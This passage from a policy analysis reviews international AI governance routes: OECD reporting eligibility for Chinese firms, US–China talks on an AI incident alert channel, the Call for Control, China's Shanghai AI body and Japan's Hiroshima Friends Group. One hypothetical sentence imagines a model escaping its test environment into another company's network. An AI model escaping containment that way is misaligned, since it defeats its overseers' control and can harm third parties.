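European law can reach Chinese developers to some extent, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A European limit would therefore cover Chinese models sold there, but not the copies already on people's computers.

### Why Chinese developers do not report

CAIDP's list of developers that reported to the OECD in the first round includes no Chinese company. The reporting framework's eligibility rules would exclude one, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI and has not adhered to the OECD's AI Recommendation. A Chinese company could probably qualify only by moving its headquarters to an eligible country.

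The Seoul commitments were more demanding than the OECD's questionnaire but were open to Chinese companies. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, was one of the sixteen original signatories in May 2024 and so promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. METR's 2025 list of published safety policies does not include one from Zhipu, so the signature is weak evidence of the company's practice. But it does show that a Chinese company was willing to sign a text on risk thresholds when its government was not.

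The OECD could open the questionnaire to developers from any country. China accepted the G20's AI principles in 2019, which drew on the OECD's Recommendation, so differences over principles need not prevent this. American officials might reasonably object to putting a Chinese company that no one has vetted on a list associated with the G7. The OECD could meet that objection by publishing Chinese companies' reports separately, without the HAIP label. These reports would be no better than the American ones at showing how much risk a company accepts, but they would let governments compare Chinese and American companies' thresholds.

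### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Talks resumed under Trump only in 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations at the Beijing summit in May discussed a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Two weeks later the G7 ministers addressed misuse by malicious actors in their declaration. The United States was therefore discussing much the same harm with its allies and its main rival.

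On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Sedensky, Bessent wanted the two leading AI countries to be more open with each other. Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI.

China accepted the idea within a week. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The United States thus had an agreement with China on an incident channel while the G7's proposed high-level group was still only an option.

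As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also have to decide how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. Suppose an American model got out of its test environment and entered a Chinese company's network, but did no damage. If the Americans considered this trivial and the Chinese an attack, the channel would fail in the kind of case it exists for. Agreeing on a threshold would force both sides to describe a harm in the same terms, which a limit on risk also requires. But a limit has to work before an incident happens, and an alert would come only afterward.

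By late October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The syndicated report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also covers his warning against "illusions" about their differences and Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails.

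The results from Shenzhen were vague. BigGo Finance reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI and a conversation about superintelligence in which the presidents did not define the term. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that pledge will work. The pledge follows a narrower one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither pledge restricts what a company may train or sell.

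The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) argues that mutual risk reduction gives the great powers a pragmatic starting point for regulating AI safety. The record so far fits this view, since alerts and human control of weapons weaken neither country's position in the race. Rules for commercial models would be harder, but the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes them in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"). He suggests that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The EU Code of Practice covers the same subject.

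### The Call for Control and the Shanghai organisation

Other governments have tried to set terms without waiting for the United States and China, the two leading powers. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which neither power signed.

The signatories want compulsory tests and possibly an outside judge, neither of which is in the Hiroshima texts. But most of the companies they want to test have their headquarters in the two countries that stayed out. The signatories can still control access to their own markets. If all of them required the same test before a sale, a developer with paying customers in Europe would have good reason to take it. A company that releases its model weights for free would have much less to lose by refusing.

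China's leaders present their own proposals as an alternative to closed groups. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, twelve days before the G7 leaders adopted the Hiroshima code, and used it to oppose exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world body for AI cooperation, which became the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at an AI conference there on 17 July 2026. These are probably much the same countries as the organisation's members.

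Xi takes the danger of losing control of AI more seriously in public than Trump does. In Washington he said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's 2023 initiative also called for testing systems according to their level of risk. But Beijing has not proposed a numerical limit or a common test, and it lets Chinese companies publish the weights of their strongest models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes open models as part of China's appeal to other governments. A country that cannot afford American systems may well value a free model above a G7 code of conduct.

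### What joining the Friends Group means

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to spread the code beyond the G7. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By August 2026 it had 69 countries and the EU. China is not a member. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, described the group as a framework of like-minded nations.

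Joining the group commits a country to almost nothing. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines it on its *Supporters* (2025) page as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. At the launch, members were expected to work with Japan on putting the principles and the code into practice, but they did not have to pass a law, persuade their companies to report or accept a limit on risk. These light requirements help explain the group's growth, so a membership of 69 is poor evidence that 69 governments would adopt a G7 limit.

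Companies and other organisations can support the process through the Partners' Community, which Japan added in February 2025 with 16 founding members. It had 38 by March 2026, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank. That month the countries and partners met in Tokyo and announced an action plan for the coming year. In the plan, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divides its voluntary projects between AI governance and the use of AI in society. Only four member governments (Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt) lead any of the projects.

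Most of the projects concern training, seminars and shared case studies. Only one of the 20 entries in the annex proposes new work on catastrophe. In it, SaferAI, a European nonprofit, planned a workshop in the first half of 2026 on modelling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI. Anthropic also mentions its safety policy, but it already publishes that.

The interoperability projects could matter more in the long run. Singapore and Japan are comparing the Hiroshima code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to see how far the two match. If the G7 later added a limit to the code, officials in the region would know which part of their own guide it affected. They would still have to decide whether to adopt the limit, and the comparison doesn't give them a reason to do so.

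### Where the routes meet the G7 track

| Route | Who takes part | What they have accepted or asked for | What it could add to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process | The G7 countries and the EU | A voluntary code and yearly reports | A text that Washington and Brussels already share |
| Friends Group | 69 countries and the EU | Support for the spirit of the process | Later adoption by other countries |
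| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | An alert channel and an exchange of testing practices | A common definition of a serious incident |
| Call for Control | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing and perhaps an oversight body | Compulsory tests and a judge |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 29 other countries | Cooperation on AI under a Chinese initiative | Contact with countries that use Chinese models |

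These routes mostly complement the G7's work. Washington and Beijing are dealing with incidents that could cause a crisis between them, which the G7 cannot do for them. The signatories of the Call for Control want a testing regime and have no reason to object if the G7 sets the threshold. Japan uses the Friends Group to spread the G7's texts to other countries, so the group does not compete with the G7.

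The Shanghai organisation is a rival, though mainly for influence over countries that build few frontier models. Governments in the Friends Group endorse the spirit of the Hiroshima process but remain free to join the Chinese body. The rivalry would harm a limit on risk only if China persuaded the organisation's members to treat G7 tests as a barrier to their development. The Call for Control could compete with the G7 more directly, because both need the time of the same European officials. If those officials gave up on Washington and built an oversight body with the other signatories, it would have little authority over American developers.

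The US–China talks could affect a G7 limit most, because Washington refuses one mainly out of fear of falling behind China. If Beijing agreed to test its companies' models before release, that objection would be much weaker, even without a common threshold. The G7 could help by agreeing on tests that American negotiators could offer to exchange with Beijing. But Washington might also decide that an alert channel with its only serious competitor is enough, and that a limit shared with its allies would restrict only American companies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which the United States is hosting.
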